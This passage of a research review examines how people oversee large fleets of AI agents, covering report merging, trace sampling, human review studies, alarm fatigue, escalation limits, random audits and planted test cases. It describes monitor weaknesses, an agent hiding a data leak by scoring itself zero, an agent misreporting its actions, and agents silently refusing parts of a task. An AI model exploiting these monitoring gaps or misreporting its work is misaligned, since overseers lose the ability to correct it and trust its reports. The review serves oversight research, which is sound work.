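Wagner assumes that every sensor reports directly to a trustworthy base station. If reports are instead merged in a tree, where each node passes up the median of its inputs, the result is easier to manipulate. If each node has ten inputs, anyone who controls five of them can move its median without limit. In a tree of depth 3, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 dishonest agents out of 1,000 are therefore enough to move the final median without limit, compared with 500 if all the agents report directly. A dishonest merge node could do even more damage by replacing all the reports below it. Wagner also expects an attacker to control only a few sensors, since each one takes effort or luck to capture, but a flaw in an AI model can affect all of its copies at once.

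A more basic difficulty is that robust methods treat unusual readings as errors. One method Wagner recommends discards the highest and lowest 5 percent of readings before averaging. Applied to the harm scores of 1,000 agents, it would discard the top 50, including the one for the data leak. Like the median, this method is better suited to combining several monitors' scores for one transcript. Taking the maximum keeps the leak visible, though one bad report can cause a false alarm. If agents score themselves, however, an agent hiding a leak can report zero, and no way of merging the scores will reveal it.

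### Keeping failed requests whole

Operators of large computer services have a problem closer to the overseer's, because they need complete records of the few requests that go wrong. A request may pass through many programs, and engineers record its path as a trace, which is made up of spans that each cover one operation. There are too many traces to keep them all.

In head sampling, a program decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for traces, notes that this cannot ensure that traces with errors are kept. If the program keeps one run in 100 at random, it has a 1 percent chance of keeping the one with the data leak. In tail sampling, the program decides after all or most of the spans are complete, so it can keep every trace that contains an error or took too long. An OpenTelemetry guide also suggests keeping a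 random share of the remaining traces, because they can reveal other problems.

Tail sampling uses a lot of resources because a central system has to collect every trace before discarding most of them. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) proposes leaving the data on the machines that produced it. Small programs called triggers detect symptoms, and the system collects a trace only after a trigger marks the request as unusual. As requests move between machines, they leave "breadcrumbs", which the system uses to find every machine that holds part of the trace. The trigger has to act before the machines run out of room for the data.

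Storage is less of a constraint for agents that mostly write text. Ten million words take up roughly 60 megabytes, so an organisation could keep a day's output from all 1,000 agents and limit only how much of it people read. Breadcrumbs would still be useful. If each record shows which agents communicated, an overseer who learns of the data leak can also retrieve the records of every agent that exchanged messages with the one that leaked the data.

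The rule for what to keep is harder to write for agents. A failed web request usually returns an error code or takes too long, but an agent can leak data without any error or delay. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool that helps people label the individual steps of agents' runs, shows a run by several agents that ended in a correct answer. Labeling the whole run a success would hide what happened in the steps. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a method for diagnosing agents' failures that includes a fallback for parts of a system that fail silently. Keeping all runs with errors is therefore a sensible minimum for AI oversight, but catching the leak requires a monitor that judges content. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), OpenAI has introduced monitoring that looks at a long run as a whole instead of single actions, which is similar to tail sampling.

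### Uses with AI agents

Developers have begun to record agents' runs in the same form as requests to a web service. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry now defines shared conventions for tracing language models and agents, whereas raw logs follow no standard. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) studies how to detect faults from such traces, and a typical run in it has between tens and a few hundred spans. Each span records the duration and status of a model call, a tool call, a handoff between agents, or a safety check's decision. Programs can count these events and merge the counts exactly.

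*Insights Generator* (2026), a system that diagnoses problems across whole collections of agent runs, combines counts with examples. One of its agents is given a hypothesis about the runs and instructed to compute statistics over all of them, then compare features in 50 to 100, repeating the closest comparisons two or three times with different samples. The agent must report whether the evidence confirms the hypothesis, how common the behaviour is, and how confident it is, based on the number of runs. It must also include at least eight pieces of evidence, each with the run's identifier and an exact quotation. An overseer could use such a report to learn how common a behaviour is and to look up the cases. However, the agent is a language model and may not follow these instructions.

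Other systems keep the original records available. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), where agents improve the software around a coding agent, one agent analyses the runs for each task and a further step merges its reports into a single overview. The agents that use the overview can check its claims against the original runs. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* groups failures by severity and by the path that led to them, then picks varied representatives, since most failures repeat one another. That saves reading, but an overseer would also need the size of each group to know how many failures a representative stands for.

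The methods from computer networks therefore work well when an overseer needs counts, the most extreme scores, or coverage, meaning how many agents the system checked. They help less with questions that nobody asked in advance. A *TAG* network discards whatever the query does not require, so an overseer could not use it to find out afterwards which model the 40 agents ran on. Databases such as *TrajectoryDB* avoid this by storing the runs, which people can then search for the causes of a failure or for unsafe behaviour. Like sensor fusion, the network methods also require a value to have the same meaning at every node, and two models may classify different actions as raising a time limit.

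Finally, an exact total of inaccurate labels is still inaccurate. If a monitor recognises 95 percent of raised time limits and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other agents, it will report about 48 cases when there are 40. An overseer who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate)/(recall − false-alarm rate).

The corrected rate here is (0.0476 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or 4 percent. But if an update to the monitor's model has raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent, the monitor will report about 67 cases per 1,000, and the old correction will give 60 instead of 40, even though every node in the tree added correctly.

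## How well do people judge AI work from condensed reports?

An overseer can misjudge a report even if every merge node worked correctly. Researchers have mostly studied this with one agent at a time. They give people an agent's finished work and an account of how the agent produced it, then ask whether the work is correct.

### Displays of one agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps with screenshots and short summaries.

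In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, but the cart held two.

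The second study compared three ways of shortening the record. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full record.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
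|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these results. But participants' reasons point to a problem with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the procedure but not mistakes in carrying it out. A merged report that describes only what agents set out to do could mislead an overseer in the same way.

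For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages also reveal which verdicts changed:

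| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed as many wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. They found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they found no error. Both effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

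The green check marks in the new display may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. Participants also had trouble judging what was missing. One said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

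### Checks that miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* studied how people check an agent's work. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in tests did not catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance.

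Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures happened because participants stopped at the required tests; they did more in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The paper's conclusion that participants never produced the evidence they needed holds for only about half of the cases. In five others, they produced the evidence but misread it.

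An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that they have understood a report. Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

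Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, yet still has to step in when something difficult goes wrong. With AI agents, the overseer also tires from long sessions of approving actions and reading dense records.

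They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The same could happen to a merge node if its developers trained it on overseers' ratings. Reassuring reports might score well because they gave the overseer less to do.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs are needed, but don't expect them to solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no display can prevent fatigue after hours of use. In response to the argument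 that well-aligned AI will not need overseers, they point out that nobody has demonstrated such systems.

In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better display made people more confident but didn't help them catch more errors, which supports the second reply. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how well people oversee agents after months of doing so.

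### Combining people's judgement with an AI's

Researchers who study human-AI complementarity look for ways to make people and AI more accurate together than either is alone. But in a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of combining human and AI judgments of whether a sentence is factually accurate, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence. The most common verdict became its final answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict was the measure of its confidence.

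In the first method, hybridization, people judged only the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower. The checker was right on 60.5 percent of these, and a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3 percent. The second method, rater assistance, gave people some of the checker's findings.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
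| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Accuracy depended heavily on what people saw. With only the search results and quotations, individual accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on uncertain sentences where the checker's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent where the checker was right, but people then did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Most merged reports resemble this second kind of help, because they give the overseer conclusions and reasons but leave out most of the evidence.

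When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people later, search results and quotations no longer helped them, and adding the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Combining the checker with people still worked, with 90.3 percent accuracy. Unaided individuals had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set, so practice may explain part of the gain from 89.3 to 91.3 percent that the table attributes to assistance.

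This improvement is evidence against a simple version of Mitchell and colleagues' claim. In *Looks Fine to Me*, too, participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. But both studies involved only hours of work, and the participants were looking for errors. Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about people who stop doing such work themselves, so they recommend regular practice without AI.

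Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves confident errors unreviewed. Based on the published accuracies, the checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences above the confidence threshold, which no person judged. Likewise, in the example of 1,000 agents, a monitor confident that the data leak was an ordinary transfer would never send it to the overseer.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary as AI improves, partly because an AI's action cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it. A commenter on their research summary objected that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would still have to check that the predictions were accurate.

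### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have studied the supervision of several machines for decades. They call the number of robots that one person can operate at once "fan-out" (not to be confused with a merge node's fan-in). Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed the formula

FO = AT/IT.

Activity time (AT) is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person must spend on each robot. A car needs its driver's attention almost the whole time it is moving, so its fan-out is one. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out.

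If an AI agent works for 30 minutes between instructions and each instruction takes the overseer two minutes, the fan-out is 15. To supervise 1,000 agents this way, the overseer would need each to work for more than 33 hours between instructions.

The estimate of 15 is probably too high. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into working out which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. At least the first part takes longer when there are more robots. If each supervised agent adds six seconds to every interaction, an overseer of ten agents needs three minutes per interaction, and the fan-out is 30/3 = 10 instead of 15.

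*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) uses another common version of the formula, (NT + IT)/IT. NT is the neglect time, or how long the person can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far. With a neglect time of 30 minutes, the example gives 16 instead of 15, because this version assumes the robot also works while the person attends to it.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. It also found tasks without such a limit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that put the limit at 8 to 12 robots.

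A re-test, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. It separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the wider the gap between the two times, the further the operator falls short of that limit. Olsen and Wood had seen signs of this when people who did not trust robots to work out low-level problems gave them shorter-term goals. Overseers of AI agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave an agent alone for too long.

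People can direct far more machines if one command covers many of them. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), one commander completed missions with a swarm of 100 robots, although their estimated workload often exceeded the threshold for overload. Earlier studies found that more robots increased workload, which often reduced performance. Adams, one of the swarm researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that those studies used ground vehicles, which meet more obstacles than aircraft.

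Merged reports could help in a similar way. An overseer who learns that 40 agents raised their time limits for the same reason can correct all of them with one instruction. But fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep usefully at work, and a commander who successfully directs 100 robots might still not notice that one is misbehaving.

### Rare faults and frequent alarms

Faults were common in the studies of AI agents. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in *Looks Fine to Me* had a defect, hidden or visible. But in the example of 1,000 agents, only one leaked data. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as weapons are in luggage screening, which psychologists call the "prevalence effect". If this effect applies to agents' reports, overseers will miss a larger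 share of faults than these studies suggest.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one where the tests had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a single success can make people less careful, although the second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six people. Overseers of real agents may see thousands of successes in a row.

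Mitchell and colleagues, reviewing decades of research on automation, also conclude that it leaves people least prepared for rare events. They don't report how often people miss such events, and a miss rate from luggage screening would be a poor guide to how people read prose.

Alarms are meant to solve this problem by telling people when to look, but people pay less attention to alarms when most are false. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied this effect, known as alarm fatigue, in clinicians who receive repeated software alerts. Alarm fatigue resembles the approval fatigue of people who authorise one agent action after another.

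Even a good monitor can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless runs. If 1,000 agents each complete one run a day and one run leaks data every 20 days, the overseer will get about 200 false alarms for each real one. An overseer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99 percent of the time but would miss every leak.

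A less sensitive monitor can therefore work better. Suppose the overseer always recognises a leak when reading an alarm carefully, but reads only 40 percent of the 200 alarms that way. The overseer then catches 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 percent, of leaks. If a less sensitive monitor catches only 80 percent of leaks but raises 20 false alarms, and the overseer reads 90 percent of its alarms carefully, the overseer catches 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 percent. The reading rates are invented, and a builder would have to measure the real ones before choosing a threshold.

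### Reports on dozens of agents or more

None of the experiments described here tested how well people judge a report merged from dozens of AI agents, and no such tests seem to exist yet. More broadly, Dhanorkar and colleagues write that most research on human oversight consists of either controlled studies of fairly artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real work.

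Developers are already designing displays for larger numbers of agents. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a dashboard for organisations that run thousands of agents. It charts how the agents are doing and how often people intervene, and a language model explains the trends in any chart the user selects in a written report. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for observing and steering fleets of agents, along with a user study that it calls small and rather homogeneous. It leaves to future work experiments in which people steer agents live, preferably many at once.

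Overseers would probably judge AI work less accurately from merged reports than participants did in studies of single agents. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study could open the agent's full record and use a browser, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. An overseer of 1,000 agents could check only a few this way. Participants also had to decide only whether one piece of work was correct. That doesn't test most of an overseer's six needs, including knowing how common a behaviour is and which patterns appear only across agents.

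The closest real case is METR's investigation, in which three experts relied on merged analyses and ran out of time to read some of them. Nobody has an answer key for the transcripts behind those analyses, so the experts' error rate is unknown.

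## Which designs keep what overseers need, and how can their losses be measured?

No single kind of report meets all six of an overseer's needs, so a builder has to combine several designs. Most of these designs have had little testing.

| Need | Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How common a behaviour is | Typed counts beside the text | Exact for sensor readings; in use for AI agents, but no published test in a merging tree |
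| Rare severe events | Escalation straight to a person | In use at AI companies, with small tests |
| Patterns across systems | A second grouping, by behaviour | In use, and has found real cases; recall unknown |
| Disagreement and uncertainty | Minority reports and measures of spread | Only proposed |
| Provenance | Links to raw output that the overseer can question anew | Tested with single agents, with mixed results |
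| What nobody checked | A statement of coverage | Companies publish partial versions; effect on overseers untested |

### Counts, groupings and dissent

A typed count is a number in a field with a fixed meaning, such as "agents that raised their time limit: 38 of 960 checked", followed by the case numbers. Each merge node writes its text as usual, while an ordinary program adds up the fields, so no language model can round the numbers or leave them out. A node that finds a single case passes up a 1 and doesn't have to decide whether one case is worth mentioning. The overseer can read a page of totals in a few minutes, but a model has to read all 10 million words once to assign the labels. The design fails if the labels are wrong or if nobody has created a label for the behaviour that matters. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a related practice, in which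 researchers profiled the activity of agents from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks to help guard against problems that would have undermined their claims about the models' abilities.

Fields can also protect qualifications that summaries tend to drop. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested notes saying that somebody had authorised a request but that nobody had verified this. Three AI monitors that saw the full notes approved almost none of 40 risky requests. After two small models shortened the notes, often to a bare statement that the request was authorised, the monitors approved 57 to 81 percent. A field reading "verified: no", which a program copies unchanged at every step, would avoid this loss. It would not make the monitors good judges, because even with the warning intact they rejected many of the 16 safe requests, and one rejected them all.

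Finding patterns across agents requires a second grouping, because a merging tree usually groups outputs by agent, which scatters the 40 raised time limits over many nodes. Suppose the first-level nodes write five 20-word descriptions of the most unusual things in each agent's run, however minor. For 1,000 agents, the descriptions come to 100,000 words, which one model with a large context window can read together or a program can cluster. The 40 cases then end up together, wherever their agents are in the tree.

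Anthropic already groups its customers' activity by user and, with Clio, across users, but nobody has published what share of coordinated accounts Clio finds. The design fails if the descriptions leave out the relevant behaviour, as Liu's note-writers left out observations whose importance was not yet clear. Requiring a fixed number of descriptions per agent might help, because a node would have to report something about every agent, but that is a guess.

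A minority report states a dissenting conclusion, how many agents reached it and their main reason. In the software repair example, it could read "Fails: 400, all on the older operating system". For numerical estimates, the equivalent is a measure of spread, such as the lowest value, the highest value and the range of the middle half. This adds perhaps 30 words per contested finding. If every finding has a few dissenters, the report becomes too long, so nodes need a rule for which dissent to omit. One option is to include dissent only if there are more dissenters than the agents' usual error rates would produce, or if they cite evidence that the majority lacked. The design cannot reveal an error that all the agents share, because none of them dissents.

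Disagreement can also reflect different standards. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models simulate reviewers and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they disagreed about at least 42. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An overseer who received only the majority label could not tell whether the reviewers disagreed about what an agent did or about how much risk was acceptable, but the minority's reason would show which.

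### Links and statements of coverage

Each statement in the report carries case numbers so that the overseer can trace its source, and clicking one opens the raw output at the relevant step. Passing a few source passages up along with the text would save some of these clicks, and doing so improved merged summaries of books and court documents. The overseer should also be able to query the raw outputs, although each new question about all 1,000 agents requires another pass over 10 million words.

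Anthropic had to ask such a question after contractors' conversations with Claude ran without its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Summaries written for another purpose would probably not have been enough for this check.

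Links don't help if overseers don't open them. Dhanorkar and colleagues see developers' skimming of their agents' work as a necessary adaptation to the limits people work under, not as laziness, so telling overseers to be more diligent is unlikely to help. Opening a link doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked an agent's claims to the evidence, participants accepted as many wrong answers as before. A display could at least show a random case with the same label beside the cited one, much as Anthropic's reviewers read both cited and random interactions. A random case can reveal an overgeneralisation that a hand-picked example would seem to confirm.

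A statement of coverage shows the overseer how much of the activity people or monitors examined. It could read "1,000 agents ran; monitors read 960 in full; 40 left no log; people read 110 items". This adds one line of text and takes almost no computing. The first number must come from a separate list of all the runs that started, because an agent that drops out of the tree doesn't report that it is missing.

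OpenAI reports that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic is outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups, according to IT Brief UK. Even a share that small could include many runs, since 0.1 percent of ten million is 10,000. According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's monitors read a 25 percent sample of the prompts and outputs in which the most common agent software took actions, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. The monitoring left out most evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had since extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

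A statement of coverage can list only known gaps. When Anthropic investigated security incidents in its own evaluations, its first search missed a set of transcripts from agents with internet access. The company found them only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The statement should also mention work that agents left undone. According to an article on Webull, Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

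### Why escalation needs a limit

Escalation keeps severe cases out of the summarisers' hands, but it uses up human attention, most of it on false alarms.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents produces 100 items a day, such as commands, messages and file changes, with an average length of 100 words. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would send people about

1,000 × 100 × 0.01 = 1,000

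harmless items a day. At three minutes each, they would take 50 hours to read. The same rate gave only ten false alarms a day when the monitor made one judgement per agent, so a false-alarm rate means little without the number of judgements. To send people only 20 harmless items a day, the monitor would need a rate of 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more real cases. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, compares two ways of reviewing 236 records of agents' activity. A fast check that passed doubtful records to a slower one caught 103 of 125 risky records and wrongly flagged 35 of 111 safe ones. The slower check alone caught 91 and wrongly flagged 20. More than half of these records were risky, so the extra false alarms may have been acceptable. If only one of 1,000 runs contained a leak, then at these rates the combined method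 would raise about 315 false alarms and the slower check alone about 180.

Anthropic uses a second stage to reduce the number of flags. In tests for the April report, its monitor flagged about 1 percent of internal traffic, and the second stage removed 95 percent of those flags. At those rates, 100,000 items a day would leave 50 for people to review. But the second stage also removed the monitor's flags on two real incidents in which Claude had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

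Escalating every action to human reviewers would not necessarily catch more dangerous ones than escalating only some. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When the monitor escalated all 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent at the best setting, which escalated 64 percent of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The decline may also be hard to notice in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can stop scrutinising what they approve long before a particular failure gets past them.

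The choice of items to escalate matters as much as their number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which escalating selected cases, instead of spreading human attention over all of them, raised the share of real problems caught by about 15 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It says its own proposal for saving reviewers' attention is still untested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but 29.6 percent of the other's, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to predict.

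A limit also needs a plan for days when more arrives than people can review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. If people can review 50 a week, as at Anthropic, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Pistillo and colleagues suggest treating a growing queue as an alarm in its own right. During a surge, it may be sensible for the overseer to pause the agents involved before reading every item.

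### What random audits can show

Escalation finds only what the monitor can recognise. In a random audit, a person instead reads raw items that a program has picked at random.

If a fault affects a share p of all items, the chance that n random items contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an auditor finds no case in 300 random items, the rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, since a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 items, or 200 hours of reading at 100 words each. The 30 safety tests that Anthropic's staff read at random show only that misuse was present in fewer than about 10 percent of the flagged safety tests.

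Random audits therefore work for common faults, such as wrong labels or false claims that a test passed, but not for single severe events. The data leak is one item in 100,000, so a random sample of 300 would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it, and a sample of 30,000 would have only a 30 percent chance.

Whether the program samples individual items or whole agents also matters. Four percent of agents raised time limits, but if each of them did so once, these changes make up only 0.04 percent of items. A sample of 300 items would have an 11 percent chance of including at least one. The full output of 100 randomly chosen agents would almost certainly include one, but would take 67 hours to read.

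The rule assumes that the reader recognises every case. If the reader recognises only a share r of them, the limit rises to 3/(nr). Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39 percent of the hidden defects. At that rate, finding no defects in 300 items would show only that fewer than 2.6 percent are faulty.

Privacy can be another obstacle. Sumers and colleagues write that having people read traffic that no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI systems. These concerns are greatest for customers' conversations, but a company's own agents may handle private data too.

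### Measuring end-to-end recall

Because random audits rarely turn up severe cases, they cannot show how often the system loses them. A builder can measure this by planting known test cases among the raw outputs and following each one until a person recognises it or it disappears. Here is an invented result for 100 planted cases:

| Step | Cases left | Share that got through this step |
|---|---|---|
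| A monitor reads the output | 95 | 95% |
| The monitor flags the case | 85 | 89% |
| The case survives later filters and summaries and reaches a person | 68 | 80% |
| The person recognises it | 51 | 75% |

End-to-end recall is 51 percent, the product of the four shares. This holds even if different steps tend to miss the same kinds of case, because each share covers only the cases that survived the earlier steps. The builder can also use the table to decide what to improve. If the later shares stayed the same, a monitor that flagged everything it read would raise recall to 57 percent, and a reader who recognised everything would raise it to 68 percent.

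Companies publish little of this. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from a research organisation that studies AI governance, covers monitoring that takes place after agents have acted. It found published information from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders cannot judge from it how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a person. GovAI also questions how much OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports proves. It recommends that companies

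1. report what fraction of outputs they monitor in each kind of deployment;
2. report what fraction of test transcripts reach human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how long detection takes;
5. make the test transcripts resemble real cases.

Anthropic's April report includes a small test of the second kind. Staff planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic says it did not run a similar test on the second stage of its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside assessors' findings can also quickly become outdated because companies keep changing their monitoring. A builder should therefore rerun the planted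 cases after every change.

Human review is the least tested step. Pistillo and colleagues report that no company has published a test of its reviewers comparable to the tests of its monitors. They point to two fields where US regulators require something similar. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Planting test cases among those that reviewers check for AI agents would take up some of their time, and someone would have to tell them a case was a test before they stopped any real agents because of it.

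A case that people recognise too late also counts as a partial failure. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that stopped when the review began would have missed most of the delay. According to AINews, OpenAI's long-term plan is for the monitor to judge actions before agents carry them out.

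### When test cases differ from real ones

The main objection to planted cases is that real ones may be harder to find. In Anthropic's April report, the newer version of its monitor flagged all of the synthetic transcripts in one test set but only five of seven real ones that involved reckless behaviour or security risks, though seven is too few for a firm conclusion. Short test cases would also overstate recall on long runs. On 20 difficult benchmark cases, the monitor's recall fell from 87 percent to 63 percent when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first.

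Builders can reduce the difference. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) often used special instructions to make agents misbehave, then removed those instructions from the monitoring program's input. It left the tasks largely unchanged and aimed for up to three variants of each kind of violation, so the results would not depend on a single wording.

Reviewers' behaviour is harder to keep realistic. People and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted cases to overstate how often reviewers catch real faults. Frequent planting also makes faults more common in the review queue. If the prevalence effect applies to this kind of review, this would keep reviewers more alert but also make the test easier than their ordinary work.

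Testing on past incidents avoids some of these problems because the incidents really happened. After finding the fourth incident in its evaluations, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging, but a method that finds half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

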